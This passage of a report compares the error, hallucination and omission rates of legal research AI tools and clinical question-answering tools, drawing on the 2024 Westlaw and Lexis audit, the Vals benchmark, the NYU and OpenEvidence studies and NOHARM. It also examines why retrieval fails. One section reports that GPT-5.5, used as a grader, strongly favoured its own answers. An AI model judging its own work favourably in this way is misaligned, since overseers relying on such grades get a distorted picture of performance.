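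When the company relented and the researchers ran the same questions through AI-Assisted Research, accuracy roughly doubled, from 19% to 41%, but so did the hallucination rate, from about 17% to 33%. The spokesperson was right that a library of practice guides could not answer many of the questions, which explains why 62% of the first tool's answers were incomplete. But when AI-Assisted Research did give an answer, access to Westlaw's full collection of cases and statutes did not make that answer more reliable.

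### The Vals benchmark of July 2025

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published the largest later test of legal research tools, *VLAIR*, in October 2025. *VLAIR* compared three specialist tools from startups (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers working without generative AI, using answers collected in the first three weeks of July 2025.

Six large American law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, helped write 200 questions typical of everyday private practice, along with model answers and the sources a good answer should cite. Vals AI later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction. No vendor saw the questions in advance. The lawyers who answered the questions came from a US firm, had two weeks, and could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI.

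At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. They gave up to three points for accuracy, up to three for the strength of the cited sources (which Vals calls authoritativeness) and up to two for presentation. Accuracy counted for 50% of the final score, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, against 69% for the lawyers. On accuracy alone, the legal tools scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71% on accuracy, according to LawSites, a legal technology news site. On sources, the legal tools averaged six points more than ChatGPT. They lost that lead only on questions about very recent developments, probably because ChatGPT searched the open web by default while the legal tools often searched only their own databases.

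A general-purpose model with web search stated the law as accurately as the specialist legal tools but was worse at citing the proper authority for it. One question asked how many states required a standard application form for hospital financial assistance. ChatGPT correctly named the two whose laws were still in force, but its only source was an article. The legal tools missed at least one of the three states in the model answer, and none mentioned Colorado, whose law had recently lapsed.

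Fourteen questions required the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these were 14 points lower on average, and only ChatGPT did as well on them as on the rest, which may be luck given so few questions. Nobody fully succeeded on the one survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi summarised a secondary source, and ChatGPT and the lawyers reached the right answer but cited only a handful of public sources.

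The AI products outscored the lawyers, but the comparison depends on how the graders treated short answers. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave the basic rule and one court ruling and scored 18%. The AI products set out the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%. On a California question about sales through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers recognised from the wording that it concerned securities and scored 100%, while some of the AI products took it for a question about real estate. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* adds that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send weak answers back.

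Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. These margins are hard to reconcile with the overall scores. They imply an overall lead of about 21 points for the AI products, but the actual lead was between 5 and 9 points.

Some features of the test made it easier than real research. Each question specified where to look, such as federal case law, which removed a common source of error. The benchmark also left out finding authority to support a particular argument. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, told Artificial Lawyer that it did not test research for court filings, "which is really where we've seen the big issues". Vals discloses that at least one of the companies it tested is also its customer.

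### Why the two sets of scores do not compare

Westlaw's 41% accuracy in 2024 and Alexi's 80% in 2025 come from tests with different products, dates, questions and definitions of "accurate", so they don't show that the tools became twice as good. Magesh and colleagues checked whether each answer was free of false statements and properly sourced, while Vals AI gave partial credit. The table applies both sets of rules to the same hypothetical answers, assuming each is clearly written.

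| Answer | Label in the 2024 audit | Weighted score in the 2025 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with the expected sources | Accurate | 100% |
| Right conclusion and sources, one minor factual error | Hallucination | 83% |
| Right, but no cited source supports it | Hallucination | 60% |
| Right, with no sources | Incomplete | 60% |
| Wrong, with no useful source | Hallucination | 10% |

A tool that made one small factual error in every answer could therefore score 83% in the benchmark, higher than any product in it, and still have a 100% hallucination rate in the audit. The benchmark also scores a misgrounded answer the same as one with no citations, although the misgrounded answer is much more likely to mislead a lawyer.

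An accuracy score of 80% means that answers averaged 2.4 points out of 3, not that 80% of them were right. If one grader marked every answer, that average could come from 20% of answers getting no points and the rest getting full marks, or from 60% of answers losing one point each. Graders also took off points for omissions, which the audit did not count as errors. A buyer therefore cannot work out from the published averages how many answers contained a false statement.

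The pattern of results within each test can still be compared across the two. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 without search hallucinated more than the legal tools. In the 2025 test, ChatGPT with search was as accurate as the three specialist tools but used weaker sources. This fits the view that much of the specialist tools' early advantage came from having search, though confirming it would require testing the same products on the same questions.

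### The companies that stayed out

The 2025 research benchmark does not include the three largest AI research platforms in law. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason, LawSites reports. The legal publisher vLex agreed to enter its tool, Vincent AI, but withdrew before publication, saying the study was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

Vals lets any vendor withdraw before it publishes. Under the same policy for its first report, in February 2025, companies could withdraw after seeing their results as long as Vals disclosed the withdrawal, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*. Lexis+ AI was one that withdrew. CoCounsel and Harvey did well in that report, but their scores do not measure how often they misstate the law. The seven tasks were mostly document work, such as summarising and extracting data, and did not include case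 law research.

Voluntary participation lets evaluators test products when vendors control access to them, and Vals says it also ensures that evaluators use each product as intended. But it probably makes the published results too favourable, since a company with a poor score has the most reason to withdraw, although a withdrawal does not prove that the score was poor. Artificial Lawyer knew of at least one large company that took part and then held back its results, and suggests that such companies may fear losing to a small rival by even one point. Such companies also complain that results are out of date by the time they appear.

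Researchers who want to test a product without the maker's help still face obstacles. A university's ordinary subscription may not include the AI features. In Canada, the University of Alberta Library's Lexis+ and Westlaw subscriptions exclude them, according to its *Legal Databases* guide, so students and staff have to arrange individual accounts. Magesh and colleagues found start-ups such as Harvey even more closed than the two big publishers. The law firm Paul Weiss has evaluated Harvey internally but published no figures.

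### What is known about the current products

A search in December 2026 found no independent error rate for legal research by CoCounsel Legal, Westlaw's Deep Research, Lexis Protégé, Harvey or Vincent AI. The search was less thorough for news reports and for reviews from outside the United States, so it may have missed an independent test. It did find small comparisons, individual errors and one test by a maker.

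Three law librarians from large firms compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI in February 2025. LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) reports that all three handled basic questions competently, with different strengths and occasional inconsistencies. A vLex executive told Artificial Lawyer, in *vLex Does Well At ‘AI Smackdown’* (2025), that the librarians had found one tool's answers deeper and its sources better targeted, and that Vincent had performed very well. The librarians used only three research scenarios, enough to compare how the tools present answers but far too few to measure how often they are wrong. A tool that gets one answer in five wrong still has about an even chance of answering all three correctly.

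Lawyers also still get answers that the cited sources don't support. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender who had asked the Westlaw and Lexis tools about insanity defences said a tool might claim that Missouri courts disagree about temporary insanity and cite a case that doesn't say so. The faulty *Farris* briefs appear to date from after August 2025, when Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal, according to LLRX. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. These incidents show that false or unsupported statements still get through, but they can't establish an error rate because nobody knows how many correct answers lawyers received over the same period.

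Thomson Reuters has published some results for its current product, CoCounsel Legal. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test in which experienced attorneys reviewed the product's work on 50 complex tasks, such as assessing an antitrust complaint and writing a memo on possible defences. The company estimated that the tasks would take a lawyer an average of six hours each. CoCounsel finished every one in under eight minutes, and the attorneys preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them.

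This result is impressive if the reference answers were good, and the tasks were longer and more realistic than those in either of the independent tests. But a memo can be better than the expert's overall and still misstate a case. On the other 60% or so of the tasks, CoCounsel's work was no better than the reference answer. Alexander does not say how much of it was worse, and he gives no error rate.

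Alexander, who is in charge of CoCounsel's reliability, also sides with the auditors in their argument with his colleague Dahn. He writes that a real case cited for a point it does not support "can be more dangerous" than an invented one, because everything about it looks credible. Thomson Reuters's test separates properly supported claims from uncited claims, fabricated authorities and claims attributed to the wrong source, so the company seems to have the numbers that outsiders lack.

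The models behind legal research tools have improved enormously since 2024, and the newer products search repeatedly before they answer, so it is reasonable to expect better results, but some evidence suggests caution. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, and the commercial tools add their own searches and citation checks. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested laboratory-built systems and found hallucinations in 8% to nearly half of answers, depending on the model, the search method and the body of law.

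### A test that would settle the present rate

The quickest useful step would be to repeat the 2024 audit on the current products. Magesh and colleagues kept a random half of their questions out of the public dataset for future use. Asking those questions again under the same grading rules would show how much each publisher's tools had improved. The publishers have a record of the questions, because the researchers had to type them into the publishers' systems, so it would be sensible to add new questions of the same kind.

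That would measure progress on hard questions. Measuring the error rate in everyday work requires a random sample of the questions lawyers ask, which only the tools' makers have. They could give an outside body a sample with clients' details removed, and that body could report the results separately from those for the hard set. Dahn's claim of 90% accuracy and the audit's finding of hallucinations in a third of answers could both turn out to be right, for different kinds of questions.

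If a tool's true error rate were 10%, a sample of about 200 questions would measure it to within 4 percentage points, easily enough to tell 10% from 33%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 860 questions. With four products and two graders for each answer, that would require almost 7,000 gradings by people who know the law. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that Vals plans to automate part of its process so that it can test more often, with people still reviewing the scores.

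The graders would need to work blind, as they did for Vals, and to record false statements and unsupported citations separately, as Magesh and colleagues did. The test should include a general-purpose model with web search, since that is now the obvious alternative to a specialist tool. It should also include lawyers working without AI, because they make mistakes too. Every result would need a product version and a date. Most importantly, companies should not be able to withdraw after seeing their scores.

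## How often do clinical question-answering tools give wrong or unsupported answers?

Evidence about clinical tools is more recent than evidence about legal tools, because researchers published three large tests of clinical products in June and July 2026. General-purpose models did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI in one test, but clinical tools did better in the other two. None of the three tests measured how often the tools cite sources that don't support their answers.

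### Real papers, unchecked claims

OpenEvidence seems to invent references rarely, if ever. Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabrications among the 4,979 references they examined, most of which were recent and came from high-impact journals. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies published between 2024 and 2026, also reports that the tool did not fabricate citations.

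A tool can still misread a real paper. The review lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among OpenEvidence's limitations. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study that examined the tool's answers about medications and found errors including misread research and a dangerously high drug dose. Neither source gives a rate for such errors.

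The best-known measurement of citation support in medicine is SourceCheckup, a Stanford evaluation published in 2025 that covered seven general-purpose models and no specialist clinical tool. It split answers into separate statements and had a language model check each one against the pages cited for it. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were not supported by their sources, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. OpenEvidence and UpToDate may well do better because they search much better collections than the open web, but someone would have to run the same check on them to find out.

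### General-purpose models ahead at NYU

Oermann's team at NYU Langone Health published the first of the 2026 comparisons, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026), in *Nature Medicine* on June 12. The team compared three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, 500 prompts from OpenAI's HealthBench, and 100 queries that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. The general-purpose models could search the web, so the study compared tools with different kinds of retrieval rather than tools with and without it.

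eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores on the two public tests, and the peer-review file published with the study gives the physicians' grades.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
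| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

Google's free AI Overview, which appears above ordinary search results, scored 3.27 on the clinicians' queries, about the same as the two clinical tools.

Only the MedQA column can be read as an error rate. OpenEvidence got about 10% of the exam questions wrong and Gemini under 3%. Twelve US physicians graded the answers to the clinicians' queries without knowing which system wrote them, and three of them scored each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. They often disagreed about individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.10 to 0.20), though their scores were usually within a point of each other. Over the whole set, all 12 ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools.

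The physicians also flagged answers they thought were harmful or hallucinated, and found no significant difference among the systems. Because such answers are rare, a hundred queries are too few to detect a small difference in how often they occur.

UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models refused 1% to 3%. UpToDate's ranking could depend on how refusals were counted. If graders gave every refusal the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate did give averaged about 3.7, better than any other system's. If the average excludes refusals, its answers were the weakest.

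Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that OpenEvidence's weakness was "communication, not knowledge", because it scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84. The graders' notes only partly support this. When a reviewer asked for an error analysis, the team sorted 101 notes on low-scoring answers into categories. OpenEvidence received 13 labels for disorganised writing, but also 15 for incomplete content and 12 for omitting safety-critical information, which is more than a problem of style. No general-purpose model received more than four labels for safety omissions. The notes were optional and the team devised the categories afterwards, so the counts are only suggestive.

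### OpenEvidence's objections and the replies

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study and wrote to the journal's editors demanding a retraction and an apology. Some of its criticisms had already come up in peer review.

The first manuscript relied only on the two public benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the sole grader of answers to OpenAI's HealthBench, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest. One reviewer called this "epistemic circularity" and wrote that incremental revision could not fix the paper's flaws. In response, the NYU team added the clinicians' queries and the blinded physicians' grades, and replaced the single grader with a majority vote of models from three companies. It also removed the statistical comparison between clinical tools and general-purpose models as groups. The reviewer still considered the model panel circular, and the team agreed to treat the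 physicians' grades as its primary evidence.

OpenEvidence's main complaint was contamination, Nadler's point that the general-purpose models had already seen the public tests. This is a serious objection to the MedQA and HealthBench results, but it cannot explain the result on the clinicians' queries, which had never been public. OpenEvidence has also continued to use MedQA. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company's Darwin model scored 100% on the test in September, when OpenEvidence released three new models. The June and July studies therefore describe older versions of the product.

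Another problem with the public benchmarks, which drew less attention, was that the systems were tested months apart. According to the peer-review file, the team collected OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025, UpToDate's in November 2025, and the general-purpose models' in February 2026. The later date gave the general-purpose models an advantage because the field moves so fast. The team ran the clinicians' queries on every system in February 2026, which is another reason to give that test the most weight.

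Reviewers also objected that the team had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but reached the general-purpose models through an API, a direct connection for software. A website's hidden instructions and formatting can change the answers. The team replied that the clinical tools had no public API, and declined to standardise the answers' length or format because clinicians see these differences in practice. But the graders did not know which system had written each answer, so they presumably saw copied text rather than OpenEvidence's own page, and the copying may have affected the scores, especially for clarity. Later evidence from the ARISE network supports the reviewers. When it tested clinical products both ways, entering questions by hand always produced lower scores, although the tests by hand were run some weeks earlier.

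OpenEvidence also accused the NYU researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It says they asked for API access to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests under the hospital's and journal's rules. The team submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, more than six months before it appeared, but that does not settle the charge without a date for the API request. Blinding would have stopped a grader from deliberately marking OpenEvidence down, but it would not have prevented bias in choosing the 100 queries, and the team has released only samples of them. UpToDate's maker also criticised the sample as small and impossible to reproduce.

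### OpenEvidence ahead on its own questions

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence contacted another group of researchers about running a new comparison, Palmer reports. Less than two weeks later, Feng and colleagues released their comparison. It tests the June 15 version of OpenEvidence against Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search, on 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14, 2026 (the Real-POCQi set).

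OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 US physicians, and 149 completed the survey. Each saw pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty and chose the better one on five measures. The main score is the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons between the two and less accurate in 15%, a win difference of 30 points. The table shows each system's result against the other three combined.

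| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 | +30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 | +3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence kept its lead in several checks. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also favored it on accuracy, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among account holders. It still led on accuracy when its answer was shorter. Length may explain much of GPT-5.5's poor results, because its answers were shorter in 83% of comparisons, and in the few where they were longer, it roughly tied on accuracy. When only "much better" ratings counted as wins, OpenEvidence's accuracy lead shrank to 9.6 points.

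These figures measure which answers physicians preferred, not how often OpenEvidence was wrong. Physicians can prefer an answer because it is right or because the other is worse. They spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, which left little time to look anything up. The source-quality scores in the table are especially weak evidence, because the physicians who gave them saw the answers without citations. A smaller group saw the citations and favoured OpenEvidence's sources even more strongly, but citations can reveal which product produced an answer.

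OpenEvidence ran the survey for the independent researchers, helped design the data collection, and paid the respondents. Only 1.2% of the physicians contacted finished the survey, so those who did may be unusual.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

A likely explanation is that each study took its questions from the users of one product. Doctors may ask GPT and OpenEvidence different things, and each product's makers have presumably tuned it to its own users. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short and the OpenEvidence questions far longer, but the 20 randomly sampled OpenEvidence questions printed with the preprint are single sentences, such as "What size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass?"

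The source of the questions cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies also reached opposite results on HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general-purpose model on that benchmark. When Feng and colleagues gave physicians 187 HealthBench questions, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, with a 14-point margin on accuracy. The NYU team had language models mark answers against OpenAI's written criteria, while Feng's physicians compared answers directly. The NYU team also tested OpenEvidence about nine months before Feng's team did. Either difference could have reversed the result.

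The grading method affects the results. When Feng's team had the three general-purpose models repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings tended to be the opposite of the physicians'. This supports the objection by UpToDate's Bonis that model graders favour answers that resemble their own. But the model graders generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so self-preference alone does not explain why OpenEvidence lost at NYU. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by other researchers, reuses the questions to study this bias across eight models.

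### NOHARM and the danger of leaving things out

The third test, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), looked at how dangerous the mistakes would be if a doctor followed the advice. ARISE published the first version in December 2025 and substantially revised it in July 2026. The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Physicians altered incidental details to protect patients, and specialists approved 10 cases in each of 10 specialties. The team then made 10 variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the right advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks including the originals.

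In one case, a woman with metastatic melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

To score such answers, the team listed 4,249 things a doctor might plausibly do across the 100 cases, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. Omitting an action rated 7 or more is an error because a good answer would include it, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error because it is harmful. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the action 1 or all three rated it 9. A language model matched each answer to the list, and its matches agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians' matches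 agreed with each other.

According to Palmer, advice from four clinical tools (AMBOSS, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and OpenEvidence) had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for 20 general-purpose and medical language models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any tool or model.

Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the four tools they compared, though three of the makers claimed victory. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that its tool had the lowest rate of severe errors, 2.9%, and the highest overall score, 86.15%. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) reports that Doximity beat OpenEvidence. An OpenEvidence press release (2026) says that physicians in the study chose its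 tool over every other AI chatbot combined, which is a measure of popularity. The study's 1,100 tasks include variants of the same cases, which tend to produce the same errors, so the tasks are statistically equivalent to only about 120 to 180 independent cases.

OpenEvidence's Nadler objected to Doximity's score. He told Lazarus (2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*) that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for a second test. ARISE had published 30% of its cases in June, before testing some of the systems. To see whether cheating would show up in the scores, the team trained one model on the public cases and gave another the answers. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases and much worse on the 70% kept private. None of the systems in the study showed that pattern, which largely answers the objection.

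More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as a test or referral that the tool failed to mention. This weakens the makers' argument that linked sources let doctors catch mistakes. A doctor who opens every cited paper may find a false statement, but the tool provides no link for advice it left out.

The omission count probably overstates the amount of bad advice somewhat. The automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without spelling it out. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without being told. However, excluding any one category of action changed the rankings little.

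The study doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, so it doesn't show how much of the clinical tools' lead comes from their trusted collections. When the prompt explicitly asked for a complete plan, the general-purpose models' scores rose and the clinical tools' scores fell. Wu and colleagues think the clinical tools' makers had already written careful instructions into their products. The clinical tools stayed ahead with either kind of prompt, but some of their lead may come from those instructions rather than from the documents they search.

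The clinical tools had no such lead in the first version of the study. PPC Land reported 11.9 severe errors per 100 cases for AMBOSS and 11.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both the products and the study changed before July, so AMBOSS's drop from 11.9 to 2.9 doesn't measure how much the product improved.

Public and charitable grants paid for much of the research. Some of the researchers, including Rodman, the regular OpenEvidence user quoted earlier, consult for Google or Google DeepMind. They tested Google's models, which did not perform best.

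### What physicians achieved with and without tools

ARISE also tested 101 generalist physicians on the same cases. Each wrote plans for six patients: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including clinical AI products. The researchers randomised the order and scored the plans the same way as the models' answers.

Physicians' plans scored modestly higher when they had access to AI, whether GPT-5.4 or tools of their choice, but still scored below plans that leading general-purpose models wrote alone. Many physicians barely used the help. Those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out good recommendations the model had given them. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than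 either the physicians' own or the model's.

The scoring favours thorough written plans, and a busy physician may leave out steps they would take with a real patient. The trial also provides little evidence about the clinical tools, because physicians in the third condition chose those tools themselves. A tool's apparent benefit could therefore come from the kind of doctor who uses it.

### Smaller studies and what doctors ask

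Smaller studies also suggest that OpenEvidence is less reliable on hard questions than on settled ones. The systematic review found that it performed best where guidelines give a clear answer, and that its accuracy varied in complex cases. It often reinforced clinicians' existing decisions rather than changing them. A small pilot reportedly found much lower accuracy, about 34%, on complex cases, but a search in December 2026 did not find the study itself, so the figure deserves little weight.

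*Battle of the Bots* compared 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot scored highest, and OpenEvidence did significantly better than five of the others. Most of the tools missed a question about risk factors for infection after a fracture, picking more familiar conditions such as diabetes instead of smoking, which the guideline named on weak evidence. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined decisions about how urgently patients need care and found that OpenEvidence's mistakes tended towards caution. In an earlier test, ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies.

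These tests do not match how doctors use the tool. *OpenEvidence* (2026), from a French-language site on medical AI, summarises an October study in *JAMA* of 271 million questions that US clinicians asked between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the questions concerned treatment and only 14% diagnosis, whereas most published evaluations cover diagnosis or exam questions. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. Feng's graders were specialists judging answers in their own fields, but many users ask because they don't know the field, and they will find a wrong answer harder to spot. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to the company.

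### Wrong answers and injured patients

None of this research documents a patient injured by an answer from OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI or AMBOSS. NOHARM's percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan. In practice, a doctor may ignore a bad suggestion or order a test the tool left out, and a patient may recover despite poor advice.

The lack of known injuries is weak evidence of safety, because the studies tested written answers and could not have detected harm to patients. If one in every 100,000 of those 271 million questions had led to an injury, about 2,700 patients would have been hurt. Tracing an injury to a tool would also be difficult, because the chart would record the doctor's decision but not what the tool had left out.

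There is equally little evidence that the tools help patients. Ghassemi, the MIT researcher, told Spichak that there was "insufficient evidence to claim that any of these systems will lead to improvements". Rodman thinks such improvements may be the wrong thing to expect of reference material. The Kenyan clinic study comes closer to real care because it followed what clinicians did with a model's advice during patient visits, but it tested none of the products compared here.

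### Designing a test both sides could accept

A fair comparison would draw equal numbers of questions from OpenEvidence, UpToDate and a hospital's general-purpose model, and collect all the answers in the same week. Specialists who did not know which system wrote each answer would mark specific errors and omissions and rate their severity, rather than only choosing the answer they preferred. They would also check the sources for the claims most likely to affect treatment. Refusals would be counted separately because they could affect UpToDate's score.

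About 240 independent cases would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a severe-error rate of 3% from one of 9%, which is roughly the gap between the best clinical tool and the best general-purpose model in NOHARM. Distinguishing 3% from 5% would take about 1,500 cases. Settling the companies' dispute over which clinical tool ranks first would therefore take far more cases than comparing clinical tools with general-purpose ones.

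To find out whether the trusted collection is responsible for any advantage, researchers would have to test one model with the same instructions using the maker's collection, the open web and no search. Only the makers can set that up. Until one does, Oermann's question of whether retrieval from excellent content improves the answers will stay open, even if everyone agrees on the rankings.

Measuring the effect on patients requires a different kind of study. Nadler told Palmer that researchers should compare readmissions, medical errors and deaths at health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Goh, who directs ARISE, thinks this is possible but warns that many other differences between hospitals could distort the result. A health system could largely avoid this problem by introducing a tool to its clinics in random order and comparing those that have it with those still waiting.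 Goh's colleague Chen points out that the technology changes faster than a randomised trial can finish. But hospitals are buying tools that their makers keep updating, and a trial could still measure the effect of giving doctors such a tool.

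## Why do errors survive when the tool can search trusted sources?

Errors survive because a trusted collection addresses only one cause of error. The search can still return the wrong documents, the tool can rely on law that no longer applies, the model can misread a good source, and the answer can lack a citation. Magesh and colleagues looked for these faults by comparing each legal tool's answer with the list of documents it had retrieved. They could not see which passages the model received, so their explanations are inferences.

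### Finding the wrong documents

When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source that defines moral turpitude. The doctrine concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials for morally wrongful acts. Moral turpitude is an unrelated legal term that sounds similar, and a search that ranks passages by closeness in meaning can easily confuse the two.

A tool sometimes has to analyze a legal question before it can find the right sources. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

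Medical searches also miss much of the information needed for a correct answer. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged the passages that a conventional RAG system found for exam-style and patients' questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and together they covered 40.7% of the statements that a correct answer needed. For 37% of the exam-style questions and 25% of the patients' questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Retrieving more passages improved coverage slowly and gave the model more irrelevant text. Commercial tools may well search better than this system.

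### Relying on law that no longer applies

A document on the right subject can still be the wrong authority. Lexis+ AI said that police may search a car without a warrant for a driver's identification, as a court had allowed in *Arturo D.* It cited *People v. Lopez*, the later California case that overruled *Arturo D.*

The tool also gave rulings from higher and lower courts equal weight. Its answer stated that the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what an employee must prove about causation in a retaliation claim under the Family and Medical Leave Act. The answer cited *Lapham v. Walgreen*, the most recent controlling decision, but also cited two older lower-court rulings as conflicting authority.

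A search based on similar wording can retrieve outdated text. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The old and new versions are almost equally close to any question about the time limit, so the search cannot identify the current one without dates or a record of which version replaced which. The paper cites an experiment in which a system that tracked versions was 90% accurate, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

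Legal publishers already use Shepard's and KeyCite to track whether cases are still good law. In spring 2024, either this information did not always reach the models in their AI tools or the models did not use it, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Similarly, when Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about tax court deadlines, the retrieved passage may have left out the crucial detail, or the model may have failed to use it.

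### Misreading the right document

Judges usually describe each side's arguments, and often a lower court's decision, before giving their own ruling. The tools sometimes confused these descriptions with the ruling. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a federal court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. In the passage it cited, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner.

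Some of the reversed holdings seem to have the same cause. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California appeals court overturned a trial court's finding that a restriction on running a grocery store was unenforceable. Westlaw's tool reported the overturned finding as the outcome.

Errors can survive even when the sources are carefully edited. Ask Practical Law AI applied the abortion standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had already overruled, and cited three Practical Law articles. All three discussed the overruling, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. At least for the models of 2024, this example counts against the view of OpenEvidence's founder, Nadler, that good sources are more than half of the solution.

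Researchers can test how well a model reads, separately from how well it searches, by giving it the right documents. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, gave models essay questions with and without the relevant statutes. When the prompt contained only sample answers, 30.8% of the references OpenAI's o3 made to laws and precedents were false. Adding the statutes reduced this to 22.8%. Among the answers that expert markers commented on, the share criticised for applying the law weakly to the facts barely changed, from 31% to 28% across the three models tested. Those models are now old, and the researchers did not supply precedents, which the models got wrong much more often than statutes.

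### Losing the citation but keeping the claim

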